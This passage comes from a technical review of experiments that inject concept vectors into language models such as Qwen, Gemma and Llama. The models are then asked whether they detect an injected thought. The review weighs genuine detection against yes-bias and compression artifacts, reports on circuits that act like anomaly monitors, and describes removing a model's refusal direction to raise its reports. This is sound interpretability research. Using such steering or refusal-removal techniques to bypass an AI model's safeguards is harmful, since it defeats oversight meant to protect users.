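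Vogel reports no significant shift on the control questions, although their odds of "yes" rose about fivefold, or 1.6 logits. The detection question shifted by 5.0 logits. Adding 5 logits to the control questions would have raised their "yes" probability to about 0.15%, and compression strong enough to remove the preference for "no" on the detection question would have brought it close to 50%. Neither happened, so a side effect that acts equally on all questions can't explain the result.

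*Small Models Can Introspect, Too* also includes a sweep over every range of consecutive layers to find where injecting "cat" most raised the probability of "yes". Steering layers 18 to 33, a range close to the best, raised it to 89% for "cat" and 73% for "bread", which wasn't used to choose the range. The answers to the control questions didn't change. Compression alone can't turn a "no" into a "yes" with a probability above 50%, so these figures are strong evidence against it as the full explanation. In reply to Godet, Vogel ran another sweep with a control question about whether the model had a special interest in fruits. The shifts were slight and peaked at different layers.

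When Vogel left the vector on and asked the model what it was thinking about, it talked about cats if layers 21 to 42 were steered, but about how it could assist the user if layers 18 to 33 were steered. With layers 18 to 33, an impulse to talk about cats therefore can't be driving the "yes", but it's also less clear that the model had anything like a thought about cats to detect. Vogel had no firm explanation for the difference.

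### Information, filler and the wrong location

Vogel's longer prompt gave the model information about introspection and also gave the researchers more text to steer. To separate these effects, Vogel replaced the information with lorem ipsum, meaningless filler text of the same length. Another version kept the information but wrongly said that the injection was only between the brackets of the model's reply. The table shows the results for "cat", with the shift converted to logits.

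| Prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Shift in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.150% | 0.522% | 1.3 |
| With information | 0.757% | 53.1% | 5.0 |
| With information, wrong location | 3.30% | 22.3% | 2.1 |
| Filler | 0.020% | 4.20% | 5.4 |

Vogel compares 53% with 4% and concludes that length alone doesn't explain the improvement. Measured in logits, though, the injection had at least as large an effect with the filler as with the information. The information mainly made the model more likely to say "yes" even without the injection, so a similar shift in logits was enough to change the answer.

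The result with the wrong location is better evidence for Vogel's view. Changing one sentence more than halved the shift, even though the unsteered model was more willing to say "yes" than before. The effect of noise in the stored text shouldn't depend on what one sentence says about it. But the sentence Vogel changed is the one that tells the model an injection has taken place, so the injection could also work by giving that sentence more weight.

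### The rise to 39%

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested nine concepts, with ten versions of each concept's vector. For their main result, they compared two prompts that accurately describe the injection, only one of which includes the information about introspection.

| Prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection |
|---|---|---|
| No added information | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Information about introspection | 0.8% | 39.2% |

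The 39.2% figure comes from an earlier version of the paper, and the current version gives 39.9%. The false positive rate rose by 0.6 percentage points, a small increase but four times the original rate. All four figures are average next-token probabilities, not shares of written answers. An average of 39% could mean a moderate effect for every concept or a very large effect for a few.

According to vgel and colleagues, they chose the nine concepts from a longer list partly because the model detected them well, so the average for ordinary nouns may be lower.

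The controls were broader than in the blog post. Under the accurate description, 16 questions with an obvious "no" and eight with an obvious "yes" shifted by less than 0.2 points. Six debatable questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, shifted by at most 6.1 points. Four questions that invite a common mistake, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points.

These results rule out the two simplest side effects, a general bias toward "yes" and a compression of the yes–no logit difference. The rise from 0.8% to 39.2% is about 4.4 logits, and a bias of that size would move the pineapple question from an even split to 99% "yes". To produce the same rise, compression would have to shrink the yes–no difference to about a tenth of its size, which would also raise a control question from 0.001% to around 26%.

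The questions about snakes and other misconceptions are more troubling because, with several prompts, their answers shifted further than the answer to the detection question did. An injection can therefore have large effects on answers the model isn't sure of. When the prompt included the information about introspection, the answer to the detection question shifted further than those in any control category.

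The broader controls also led Pearson-Vogel and colleagues to stop counting an earlier result as detection of a foreign model. In the blog post, Vogel had a version of Qwen fine-tuned on insecure code process the first message, then switched back to the original model. "Yes" rose from 0.757% to 6.0%, while answers to questions with an obvious "no" barely changed. In the paper, the same kind of switch shifted answers to the debatable questions by an average of 11.9 points and to the detection question by only 0.8.

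They also replaced each concept vector with random noise of the same length. Averaged over 16 prompts, noise raised "yes" by 0.24 points, while concept vectors raised it by 21.1. The vector's length alone therefore doesn't explain the increase, although a random direction may also disturb the model's computations less than a concept vector does.

The results depend heavily on the prompt. Falsely telling the model that researchers had fine-tuned its weights worked about as well as the accurate description. Asking whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" worked better, with a balanced accuracy of 68% to 84%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the "yes" probability with an injection and the "no" probability without one, so guessing gives 50%. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that a model could answer the salience question correctly just because the concept is influencing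 it.

The effect reversed with one prompt, which combined the accurate description with a poetic text about attention. With this prompt, an injection lowered the chance of "yes" from 46.9% to 30.2%. A yes-bias would have raised it and compression would have moved it toward 50%, so neither explains the drop. Detection doesn't explain it either, because a model that detected the injection should have said "yes" more often.

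### Which of nine concepts

Qwen couldn't name the injected concept freely, so Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave it a numbered list of the nine concepts and "no injection" and asked for a number. They shuffled the list five times and averaged the results. They then measured how much the model's choice revealed about the injected concept, using mutual information:

I(X;Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))]

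Here X is the injected concept and Y is the chosen one. Mutual information is measured in bits, each of which halves the number of equally likely candidates. It is zero if the choice has nothing to do with the injection. Identifying the injected concept every time from nine equally likely ones takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

The information about introspection raised mutual information from 0.62 to 1.05 bits. This is like narrowing nine candidates to about 4.3 instead of about 5.9. The highest mutual information with any prompt was 1.66 bits.

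Pearson-Vogel and colleagues correctly argue that this rules out generic noise, because a disturbance that is the same for every concept can't make the choice depend on which concept they injected. But consistent mistakes also raise mutual information. A model that always chose "bread" for cats and "cats" for bread would score as well on those two concepts as one that got both right. The results for single concepts are therefore more informative, and those given here are from runs with the information about introspection.

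| Concept | Chosen when injected | Chosen on average over all nine |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The model chose "programming" or "truth" three-quarters of the time, whichever concept was injected. Its average accuracy was about 30%, compared with 11% by chance, and most of its correct answers came from these two concepts. The result for "love" is more convincing, because the model rarely chose it otherwise and chose it eight times as often as average when it was injected. "Cats" had produced the large rise in "yes" answers in the blog post, yet the model almost never picked it from the list.

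The researchers used the logit lens to read Qwen's choice at layer 62 of 64 and left out the "no injection" option, so these figures also don't describe the answers Qwen would give. Mutual information dropped sharply in the last two layers, as did the "yes" signal, which first appeared around layer 48 and approached 100% near layer 60 with the best prompts. Part of that signal isn't specific to injections, since Vogel saw a smaller rise in "yes" in the same late layers of the unsteered model.

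### Persistence or recognition

Lederman and Mahowald accept that the effects of steering persist in the cache but argue that the model may not recognize them. Injecting the concept of love could still make the word "love" more likely later, without the model detecting that anything had happened to it. In their test on Qwen3-235B, the model gave correct names much less often when steering stopped at the end of the prompt.

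The numbered list answers a narrow form of this objection. If the injection only made the word "love" more likely, it wouldn't help the model choose "7" on one trial and "2" on the next. The model has to connect the injected concept with its number in that trial's list.

The model could pick the injected concept from the list without recognizing an injection. The stored trace of "love" may make that word stand out in the list, much as an injection can make one sentence stand out in the location task. A useful control would keep the injection and the list but ask which word the model likes best. If the answers followed the injection just as closely, the original result could be explained without the model reporting on its own state.

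Berg and Kaiser found that stored traces can influence answers in this way. They gave models descriptions of two meaningless "zones" and steered only the text about one of them. With steering off, five of the seven models tended to choose that zone after positive steering and avoid it after negative steering. In the three models tested, the effect was about as large when the steered text described a visit by someone named Maya as when it described the model's own visit. Steering also changed the models' predictions about what a person who had visited neither zone would choose. The trace's content affected the choice, but the models seem to have treated it as a fact about the zone.

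Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that prompts with a higher probability of "yes" after an injection tended to have higher mutual information. The correlation was 0.58 in the first version of the paper and is 0.68 in the current one. They take this as a hint that both depend on the same ability. But this "yes" probability doesn't account for false positives, so a prompt that makes the model say "yes" to everything scores well. Mutual information was highest where the model couldn't tell injections from control trials.

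The current version of the paper accepts most of the objection. It claims only that an injected representation persists and that the model uses it when answering, and it grants that anomaly detection combined with persistence could produce both results. The data therefore show that usable information about the concept persists, which *Introspection or entropy?* did not find in its yes-or-no questions, but they don't show that the model recognizes the concept as injected.

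### Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated the experiment on two larger models, with three versions of each vector. The correlation between "yes" and mutual information was weak and not statistically significant in either model, which makes it less likely that a single ability underlies both.

Llama 3.3 70B had a balanced accuracy of 75.2% with the accurate description alone. Adding the information about introspection lowered it to 37.9%, worse than guessing, because the model now said "yes" 97% of the time without an injection. An injection must therefore have lowered "yes" to about 73%. The injection weakened a "no" under one prompt and a "yes" under the other, as expected from compression. Answers to the control questions barely changed, so if compression is responsible, it mostly affected the question about injections.

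Qwen2.5-72B distinguished most clearly between trials with and without an injection. Its balanced accuracy was 55% with the short prompt but 79% to 94% with any of the added texts, including the filler and a cheerful piece about gardening. Since the researchers steered those texts too, the amount of steered text may matter more in this model than its content. The highest score, 96.6%, came from a prompt that combined the poetic text with the false claim about fine-tuning. A score that high requires a "yes" probability of at least 93% after an injection, far more than compression could produce. However, the model was confirming that researchers had fine-tuned its weights, which they had not done, so its answers followed the injection closely without showing any knowledge of what kind of change it was.

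Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. They steered only the short question at the end of the prompt, so the two results are compatible if this model's answer changes only after a long stretch of steered text.

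## Gemma 3 27B: the internal features that respond to an injection

A model's answers alone rarely show whether it has detected an injection or has only become less inclined to say "no". To distinguish the two, Macar and colleagues traced injections through Gemma 3 27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They recorded which internal features became more or less active as injection strength increased, then changed those features to see whether the answer changed. Lindsey was one of the study's two advisers.

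### Detection rates for 500 concepts

The study used Lindsey's prompt with 500 concepts and 100 trials of each, at layer 37 and strength 4. The grader counted incoherent answers as failures to detect, so the rates cover all trials, not just the readable ones. The vectors had an average length of 4,664, so at strength 4 the injected vectors had an average length of about 18,700. *Did I See It or Think It?* used the same model and layer but reports the vector's length relative to the activation at that position, which is easier to compare. Gemma's detection rate was 44.7% when the vector was one-fifth as long as the activation. At two-fifths, the injection could already disrupt the required answer format, so the useful range is narrow.

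In Macar and colleagues' tests, Gemma reported an injection on 38.2% of injection trials and never on control trials. The rate varied greatly between concepts. Gemma reported an injection on every trial for garlic, on 97% of trials for trees, and on at least 90% of trials for 55 of the 500 concepts. It never reported one for 63 others, including silk, mirrors and irony. Compression alone can't explain the rates above 50%. A yes-bias of one fixed size can't explain the differences between concepts, but a bias that varied from vector to vector could.

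The absence of false positives depends on small details of the prompt. The reported results come from prompts with trial numbers 1 to 10. Some higher numbers made Gemma report injections that had not happened, and "Trial 30" reliably made it report a thought about apples.

Gemma still reported injections at a moderate rate, with no false positives, when the prompt rewarded detection but penalized any mention of a concept. This is further evidence against Shiller's suggestion that a model answers "yes" so that it can mention the concept.

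### Gates and evidence carriers

Besides attention, each layer contains a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. To see which parts matter, Macar and colleagues ran the model with an injection and replaced one part's output with that part's average output from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of layer 45's MLP had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, while replacing whole attention layers made little difference. They also copied each part's output from a run with an injection into a run without one, and only the output of layer 45's MLP clearly raised detection.

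An MLP's output consists of thousands of numbers that seldom mean anything on their own. The researchers therefore used transcoders, which are separately trained networks that approximate an MLP's output as a sum of features. Only a few features are active at once, out of about 262,000 per layer in Google's transcoders for Gemma. Researchers can guess what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

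Macar and colleagues scored each feature by how far it pushed the answer toward "yes" or "no":

score = a × d · (u_yes − u_no)

Here a is the feature's activation, d is the direction it adds to the residual stream, and u_yes and u_no are the directions from which the model computes the two logits. A negative score means the feature pushes the model toward "no". The 200 features with the most negative scores became the candidate "gates".

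The top-ranked gate is in layer 45. In ordinary text, it is most active around an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no" or "a strict no-no". On the detection question, it is most active without an injection, and its activity falls as the researchers add or subtract more of the vector, so a graph of activity against injection strength looks like an upside-down V.

A single transcoder feature can't produce this shape, because its response to a vector rises in one direction and falls in the other. Macar and colleagues therefore searched earlier layers for "evidence carriers", features that become steadily more active as strength increases and that reduce the gates' activity. In the invented example below, one carrier responds to adding the vector and another to subtracting it. The gate's activity starts at 8 and falls by 2 for each unit of carrier activity. The yes–no logit difference is 1 minus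 half the gate's activity.

| Injection strength | Carrier for adding | Carrier for subtracting | Gate | Yes–no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | +1 |
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

At strength 4 the answer becomes "yes", although nothing new pushes toward it. The rest of the network pushed slightly toward "yes" all along, and the gate no longer outweighs that push.

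In Gemma, the carriers are most common in layer 38, just after the injection, and the gates lie in layers 45 to 61. Some carriers are specific to a concept. For example, injecting "granite" activates a carrier for geological terms, and injecting "constellations" activates one for astronomy. Other carriers respond to interjections and informal transitions, and activate for many different concepts. The researchers selected carriers partly because their activation rose with injection strength and they pointed against the gates, so finding that pattern in the carriers is not a discovery in itself. Changing the features provides better evidence.

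### Restoring and copying feature values

In this study's feature experiments, "ablating" a feature means restoring the value it has without an injection, although the word usually means removing part of a network. Because an injection silences the gates, ablating a gate switches it back on. To move a feature from its current value F to a target value T, the researchers added (T − F) × d to the MLP's output without changing the rest of that output. In the reverse test, called patching, they copied values from a steered run into an unsteered one.

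| Features changed | Detection after restoring unsteered values in a steered run | Detection after copying steered values into an unsteered run |
|---|---|---|
| 200 gates | Falls from 39.5% to 10.1% | Up to 25.1% |
| About 441,000 evidence carriers | Falls from 38.6% to 13.8% | About 10.5% |
| 200 features that most favor "yes" | Little change | Near zero |

Switching the gates back on removed about three-quarters of the detections, so most detections depend on the gates turning off. Turning them off in an unsteered run made Gemma falsely report an injection on up to a quarter of trials. The features that most favor "yes" had no measurable effect in either test. Detection in Gemma therefore depends more on weakening the features that favor "no" than on activating those that favor "yes".

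The carriers' influence is spread over about 7% of the transcoder features in those layers, and no small group of them is essential. Restoring all of them at strength 4 roughly doubled the top gate's activity, while restoring features with little connection to the gate barely changed it.

Gemma names the concept largely through other pathways. When the researchers wrote the claim of detection themselves and Gemma only had to name the concept, restoring the gates lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 46.2%.

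The top gate's activity correlates more strongly with injection strength (−0.85) than with detection (−0.23). Its activity also falls when the injected concept is monuments, which Gemma never reported, though it tends to fall less for such concepts. Other features must help determine whether an injection of a given strength leads to a report.

Zou and colleagues point out that transcoders only approximate a model, so their features may not match the model's computation exactly. In three smaller models, they found that attention heads control whether the model reports an injection. Macar and colleagues found no such head in Gemma 3 27B. The tasks may explain the difference. Zou and colleagues altered one earlier token, so attention had to carry the information from that token to the answer.

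### Checks for a single "yes" direction

Some concept vectors may happen to point in a direction that promotes "yes". To test this, Macar and colleagues divided the concepts into those that Gemma reported on at least 32% of trials and those it reported less often. They computed the direction from the average of the rarely reported vectors to the average of the often reported ones, and split every vector into a part along that direction and a remainder. They then exchanged parts between the two groups. If this direction fully explained the difference in detection rates, exchanging the parts along it would swap the rates, and exchanging the remainders would change nothing.

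| Concepts | Original vector | Part along the direction exchanged | Remainder exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often reported | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Rarely reported | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Both parts matter about equally. The direction accounts for about 31% of the variation in detection rates between concepts, but steering along it also made Gemma's answers to ordinary prompts more assertive and less cautious. A vector with a large component in this direction might therefore produce a "yes" partly by making the model bolder. Macar and colleagues accept that an effect of this kind may contribute.

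They also steered Gemma with the difference between two concept vectors, first A − B and then B − A. If detection depended on one direction that promotes "yes", at most one of these could trigger it. Both did in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of often reported concepts, compared with 3.2% of 1,000 pairs of rarely reported ones. This is strong evidence against a bias toward "yes" along a single direction. As with Claude's reversed vectors, it is not evidence against the possibility that steering weakens the model's tendency to answer "no".

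Vector length doesn't explain which concepts Gemma reports. Gemma reported concepts with longer vectors slightly less often, with a correlation of −0.15, but the correlation was +0.16 after the researchers accounted for the main direction. The standard deviation of the lengths was only about a fifth of their average, while the study's injection strengths varied eightfold. These correlations therefore compare concepts at a single injection strength and can't show that strength is unimportant.

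### What preference training changes

The base version of Gemma 3 27B, which has had no assistant training, reported an injection about as often on control trials (42.3%) as on injection trials at strengths up to 4 (39.5% to 41.7%). Its top gate also shows a much weaker upside-down V.

To find the stage of training at which this changes, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers publish a copy from each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, OLMo still reported many injections that had not happened. It first distinguished trials with an injection from trials without one after direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers then trained the fine-tuned model themselves in several ways.

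| Training | Detection rate minus false positive rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None beyond supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| More fine-tuning, on preferred answers only | −13.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 |

The subject of the training data hardly mattered. Training on only multilingual pairs gave +14.9 points, and training on only code gave +8.3. The data therefore probably did not teach OLMo anything specific to injections.

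The negative scores mean that OLMo claimed an injection less often when there was one. So an injection lowered the rate of claims in versions that made many false claims and raised it in versions that made few. This would happen if the injection weakened whichever answer the model normally gave. The grading could also have contributed to the negative scores, because an incoherent answer counted as a failure to detect.

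A weakened default could also explain the results for Gemma. Suppose an injection shrinks every yes–no difference to a tenth of its size. The base model's false positive rate of 42.3% corresponds to a difference of −0.31, which would shrink to −0.03, or 49% "yes". If assistant training has moved the difference to −6, or about 0.2% "yes", the same injection would bring it to −0.6, or 35%. The trained model would seem to have gained an ability to detect injections, although the injection acts on both models in the same way. The base model's actual rate did not rise, but the coherence rule could hide a rise of a few points.

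Other experiments on OLMo models suggest that some of the necessary information is present before preference training. Rubin and colleagues found that a base model could locate an injection, though they note that their task doesn't directly test the yes-or-no result. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations for one of two sentences, either by adding random noise or by setting some activations to zero (dropout). The base version of OLMo-3.1-32B identified the disturbed sentence more often than chance. When asked whether a disturbance had occurred at all, the model was more reluctant to say "yes" when uncertain after DPO, but no less sensitive. Preference training may therefore mainly change how a model uses such information in a yes-or-no answer.

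### Removing refusal and adding a bias vector

Assistant training also teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and Macar and colleagues suspected that it teaches them to deny having thoughts. They estimated a refusal direction r at each layer from the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and then removed it:

h′ = h − w (h · r / ‖r‖²) r

The weight w sets how much of the direction the researchers removed. At strength 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and detection with the right name rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False positives rose from zero to 7.3%. They chose strength 2 because higher strengths damaged the altered model's coherence, so its 63.8% is not comparable with the original model's 38.2% at strength 4.

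The change may have made Gemma more likely to say "yes" without making it better at distinguishing injection trials from control trials. The detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, a shift of about 2.7 logits, and the same shift would raise a false positive rate of 0.5% to 7.3%. At a rate of 0.5%, more than half of all samples of 100 control trials would contain no false positives. The gap between the detection and false positive rates still became much wider, which is useful to anyone who wants reports from the model.

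Results from further training support the idea that learned denial suppresses reports of injections. Macar and colleagues trained five models on about 1,000 pairs of answers in which the preferred answer affirmed some functional counterpart of internal states and the rejected one denied it. At strength 2, detection rose in all five models and false positives stayed near zero. Training on pairs that only favored an emotional style produced many false positives. These results fit Shiller's suspicion that training makes models resist reporting tampering. The gates are a separate obstacle, since their upside-down V pattern remained after the refusal direction was removed.

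The researchers also trained a bias vector, which they added to one MLP's output on every trial, with or without an injection. They trained it on 400 concepts, using short answers that affirmed or denied an injected thought. On 100 other concepts, the best version raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and detection with correct naming of the concept by 54.7, with no false positives. Because the vector is the same on every trial, it contains no information about which trials include an injection, so the model's activations must already have contained that information.

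But the bias vector did not improve self-knowledge in general. Macar and colleagues found that it made Gemma's written reasoning less likely to mention a hint that had changed its answer. The rate fell from 37.5% to 21.5% on one exam and from 44.6% to 19.4% on another. Gemma also recognized text that the researchers had written in its name less often, with the rate falling from 36.3% to 16.1%. Its responses in these tests were roughly half as long as without the vector, or shorter, which the researchers attribute to the brief, assertive answers used in training. The bias vector improves reports of steering, but adding it is also a form of steering, and it has side effects that the detection test doesn't measure.

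### A monitor or a failing default

Macar and colleagues interpret the circuit as a monitor for anomalies. On this reading, each carrier responds along its own directions to activations that don't suit the context, and the gates combine the carriers' signals into a decision. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate internal process, not just accurate answers, and cite the study as a first step toward it.

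Another interpretation of the same circuit is that the model answers "no" by default and the injection disrupts that default. The top gates are features for ordinary uses of the word "no" and are not specific to injections. If a large disturbance changes hundreds of thousands of features at once, many of those changes may happen to suppress the gates, which would remove the "no" even if nothing in the network represented an anomaly.

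These readings are hard to separate because a failing default can work as a monitor. For example, a train's brakes come on if the driver stops pressing a pedal. This reliably detects an incapacitated driver, but the system registers only that the pressure has stopped, so it would also stop the train if the driver bent down to pick something up. Which reading is right depends on which disturbances silence the gates, and whether they do so only when the question is about injected thoughts.

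Vectors without meaning would help to answer this, provided they disrupt the model as much as concept vectors do. A monitor could respond to any disturbance or mainly to directions that the model has learned to use, and the predictions differ:

| Test with an equally disruptive, meaningless vector | Failing default | Monitor for any disturbance | Monitor for learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
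| Reports of an injection | As many as with concept vectors | As many as with concept vectors | Fewer |
| An equally firm "no" to an unrelated question | Weakens about as much | Changes little | Changes little |

Tests with vectors of equal length mostly suggest that models respond specifically to learned directions. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Gemma 3 27B reported 44.7% of concept injections but none of 150 random vectors at the same layer and relative strength. The three smaller models that Zou and colleagues tested didn't respond to random vectors either, although Claude Opus 4.1 reported a few at high strength. But in *Introspection or confusion?*, random vectors changed Mistral Small's "no" to "yes" much as a concept vector did. *Did I See It or Think It?* also acknowledges that vectors of equal length don't necessarily disrupt a model equally. Gemma's result could therefore also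 come from a failure of its default response, if random vectors disturb its gates less than concept vectors do.

Fornasiere and colleagues show that models can report a strong enough disturbance even if it carries no meaning. They applied noise or dropout at every layer while the model processed a single sentence, using only strengths at which models still answered simple questions correctly at least 95% of the time. Without a disturbance, none of their eight models said "yes" on more than 12.6% of trials. At the highest strengths, most said "yes" on at least 95.9% of trials with noise and at least 66% with dropout. Control questions showed that the disturbances did not simply push the models toward "yes". This favors a mechanism that detects any disturbance over a default answer that breaks down regardless of the question, but the eight models did not include Gemma 3 27B.

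There is less evidence on unrelated questions for Gemma 3 27B. *Did I See It or Think It?* asked it 100 factual questions with the answer "no", and concept injections never changed one of those answers to "yes". That counts against a broad failure of "no", but counting answers could miss a shift like the one Hahami and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers could test this directly in Gemma by strengthening random vectors until they change its predictions on neutral text as much as concept vectors do, then recording the gates' activity on the detection question and on factual questions with an equally firm "no". If the gates stopped activating for both kinds of vector and both kinds of question, a failure of the default "no" would be the better explanation.

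## Weaker, briefer and more natural interventions

If an injection is too slight to disrupt a model, disruption cannot explain a correct report. But models that haven't been taught to report injections mostly miss slight ones. Gemma 3 27B missed about nine in ten at strength 2. Some researchers have therefore used fine-tuning or examples in the prompt to teach models to report weaker or briefer injections. Separate research on controlling models has produced steering methods that keep activations closer to natural ones.

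### Fine-tuning models to report injections

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They built concept vectors much as Lindsey had and added each one at one layer, only at the last token of the prompt. The models learned to answer with sentences such as "I detect an injected thought about [concept]." The researchers did not rescale the vectors, so strength 1 adds exactly the difference between the activations for the concept and the average for 152 neutral words.

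The table shows results for five of the models on 121 concepts that were not in the training data, at strengths 1 to 8.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Concept named after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

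No trained model reported an injection on the control trials. That result may not be entirely stable, because Gemma 2 9B had false positive rates of 4% to 6% in a separate test of different token positions.

Gemma 2 9B detected 0% of injections at strength 0.5, 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2. The training data included injections at strength 0.5, so the model didn't miss them for lack of examples. Rivera and Africa had predicted a steep rise from a simple statistical model. They treat natural activations as a bell-shaped cloud with covariance Σ, which an injection shifts by αv. The best possible detector measures movement along v and gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. Its signal-to-noise ratio is

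SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the distance between the detector's average scores with and without an injection, in standard deviations. If the detector has a 1% false positive rate, a detection rate of 56% at strength 1 implies an SNR of about 2.5. Halving the strength would lower detection to about 14%, and doubling it would raise detection above 99%. The measured rates rise from near zero to near 100% over about the same range. But a steep rise doesn't show what the model is detecting, because a side effect that pushes the answer toward "yes" in proportion to strength would also produce one.

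### Introspection or a detector of foreign vectors

Singh and colleagues exclude fine-tuned models from their question about introspection because training may install a mechanism for one task rather than reveal a general capacity. Rivera and Africa's own tests on Gemma 2 9B mostly support this concern. They gave the trained model vectors for the same kinds of concept, built by other methods and scaled to the same average length. The cosine measures how closely each vector's direction matches that of the training vectors (1 means identical, 0 means unrelated).

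| How the vector was built | Cosine with training vectors | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
| Difference of cluster centers | 0.91 | 96% |
| Weights of a logistic regression classifier | 0.86 | 91% |
| Weights of a ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| Main direction of variation (PCA) | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

Rivera and Africa conclude that the model learned to detect a family of directions, not anomalies in general. However, one-eighth of the training examples contained random vectors of matched length, with "no injection" as the correct answer, so training at least partly explains why the model ignores random vectors. That answer is correct in the sense that no thought was injected, but the random vectors did alter the model's activations.

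The PCA result may also reflect a low effective strength. At strength 2, a vector with a cosine of 0.29 to the training direction contains only as much of that direction as a concept vector at strength 0.57, where the detector barely responds. And if PCA vectors don't evoke the concept, the model had no thought about it to report. Testing whether they make the model talk about the concept could check this.

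The trained Gemma 2 9B seems to detect injected vectors by turning their effects toward one shared direction. Vectors for different concepts point in different directions at layer 28, and later layers gradually align their effects. A single linear formula predicts the resulting disturbance well. When Rivera and Africa skipped the intermediate layers and added the predicted disturbance directly at layer 41, the probability of a detection matched that of a normal injection (50.3% against 50.2%). Adding the original vector at layer 41 didn't raise the probability. The untrained model transforms vectors in a similarly predictable way, but toward a direction that the trained model doesn't treat as a sign of injection. Training thus seems to have redirected an existing computation. The bias vector in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by contrast, left the model's weights unchanged.

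For the concept "anger", the transformed disturbance pushes the model strongly toward the token "Yes" and away from "No". If the same happens when the question is about geography, training has taught the model a yes-bias. The other results can't rule this out, since a yes-bias would be compatible with a high detection rate and no false positives. It would not explain how the models name the concept, mostly after the vector has stopped acting.

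The training also lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on the MMLU exam from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on grade-school math problems from 82.8% to 13.0%. Detecting an injection did not help models resist it. When Rivera and Africa steered five models toward wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the untrained ones. This was partly because strong steering often garbled the untrained models' answers, while the trained models stayed fluent.

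### The same training at strength 1

In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman checked whether training had biased the model toward answering yes. They trained Gemma 3 27B to detect injections of 300 nouns at strength 1, steering only the prompt, and tested it on 50 other nouns. The trained model detected every injection, with no false positives. A version also trained to name the concept named it correctly 84.6% of the time. Before training, with a system prompt telling it to follow the instructions, the model reported 37.2% of injections but also claimed one on 75.4% of control trials.

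Some of their prompts asked for answers other than "yes" and "no", such as "east" if there was an injection and "west" if there wasn't. A fixed push toward "yes" would not help the model answer those prompts correctly. But the same prompts appeared in training and testing, so the model could have learned a separate push for each one.

Thompson and colleagues also asked the model 24 unrelated questions with and without an injection. They had trained several sizes of adapter (a small set of added weights). With the smaller adapters, injections made the model more likely to answer "yes" incorrectly. This effect was weakest with the largest adapter, so they used that one for the final tests. Training can evidently produce the bias that a detection test needs to rule out, and 24 questions are too few to show that the final model is free of it.

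Training the model only to detect injections hardly helped it name the injected concepts, raising its success rate from 0% to 2.6%. Neither this training nor training to name concepts significantly improved the model's ability to think about a concept on request, measured by how strongly the concept appeared in its activations. The trained models also did no better at stating the opposite of an injected concept, or whether it was living or nonliving, without naming it. When asked whether the injected concept was living or nonliving, the version trained to name concepts answered "Popes" for popes and "living" for concrete.

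Thompson and colleagues conclude that the learned ability has little to do with a model of the self. The failures to transfer are evidence for a specialized detector, but the tests with opposites and categories used only six concepts each. A model that has just learned to answer such prompts with the concept's name might also struggle to follow a new instruction, even if it could use the concept in other ways.

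### Introspection Fine-Tuning

Hahami and colleagues trained small Llama models to say where an injection was, rather than to answer "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning* first repeats the yes-bias result for Llama 3.1 8B, probably from the same measurement as *Detecting the Disturbance*, since the settings and figures match. An appendix gives the same figures for a control question about whether 1+1=3, but concludes that the "yes" answers show genuine sensitivity to the injection. That conclusion appears to rest on misreading the difference between the two shifts, which is near zero, as the shift on the control question. The figures support the main text's conclusion that the yes-or-no test is confounded.

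The researchers trained the models on the familiar task of choosing among ten sentences, then tested them on 50 new concepts. They also tested whether the trained models could tell which of two injections was stronger, a task they had not practiced. The table shows average accuracy over all the layers and strengths tested.

| Model | Location before training | Location after training | Strength comparison before | Strength comparison after |
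|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 30.2% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 44.1% | 48.1% |

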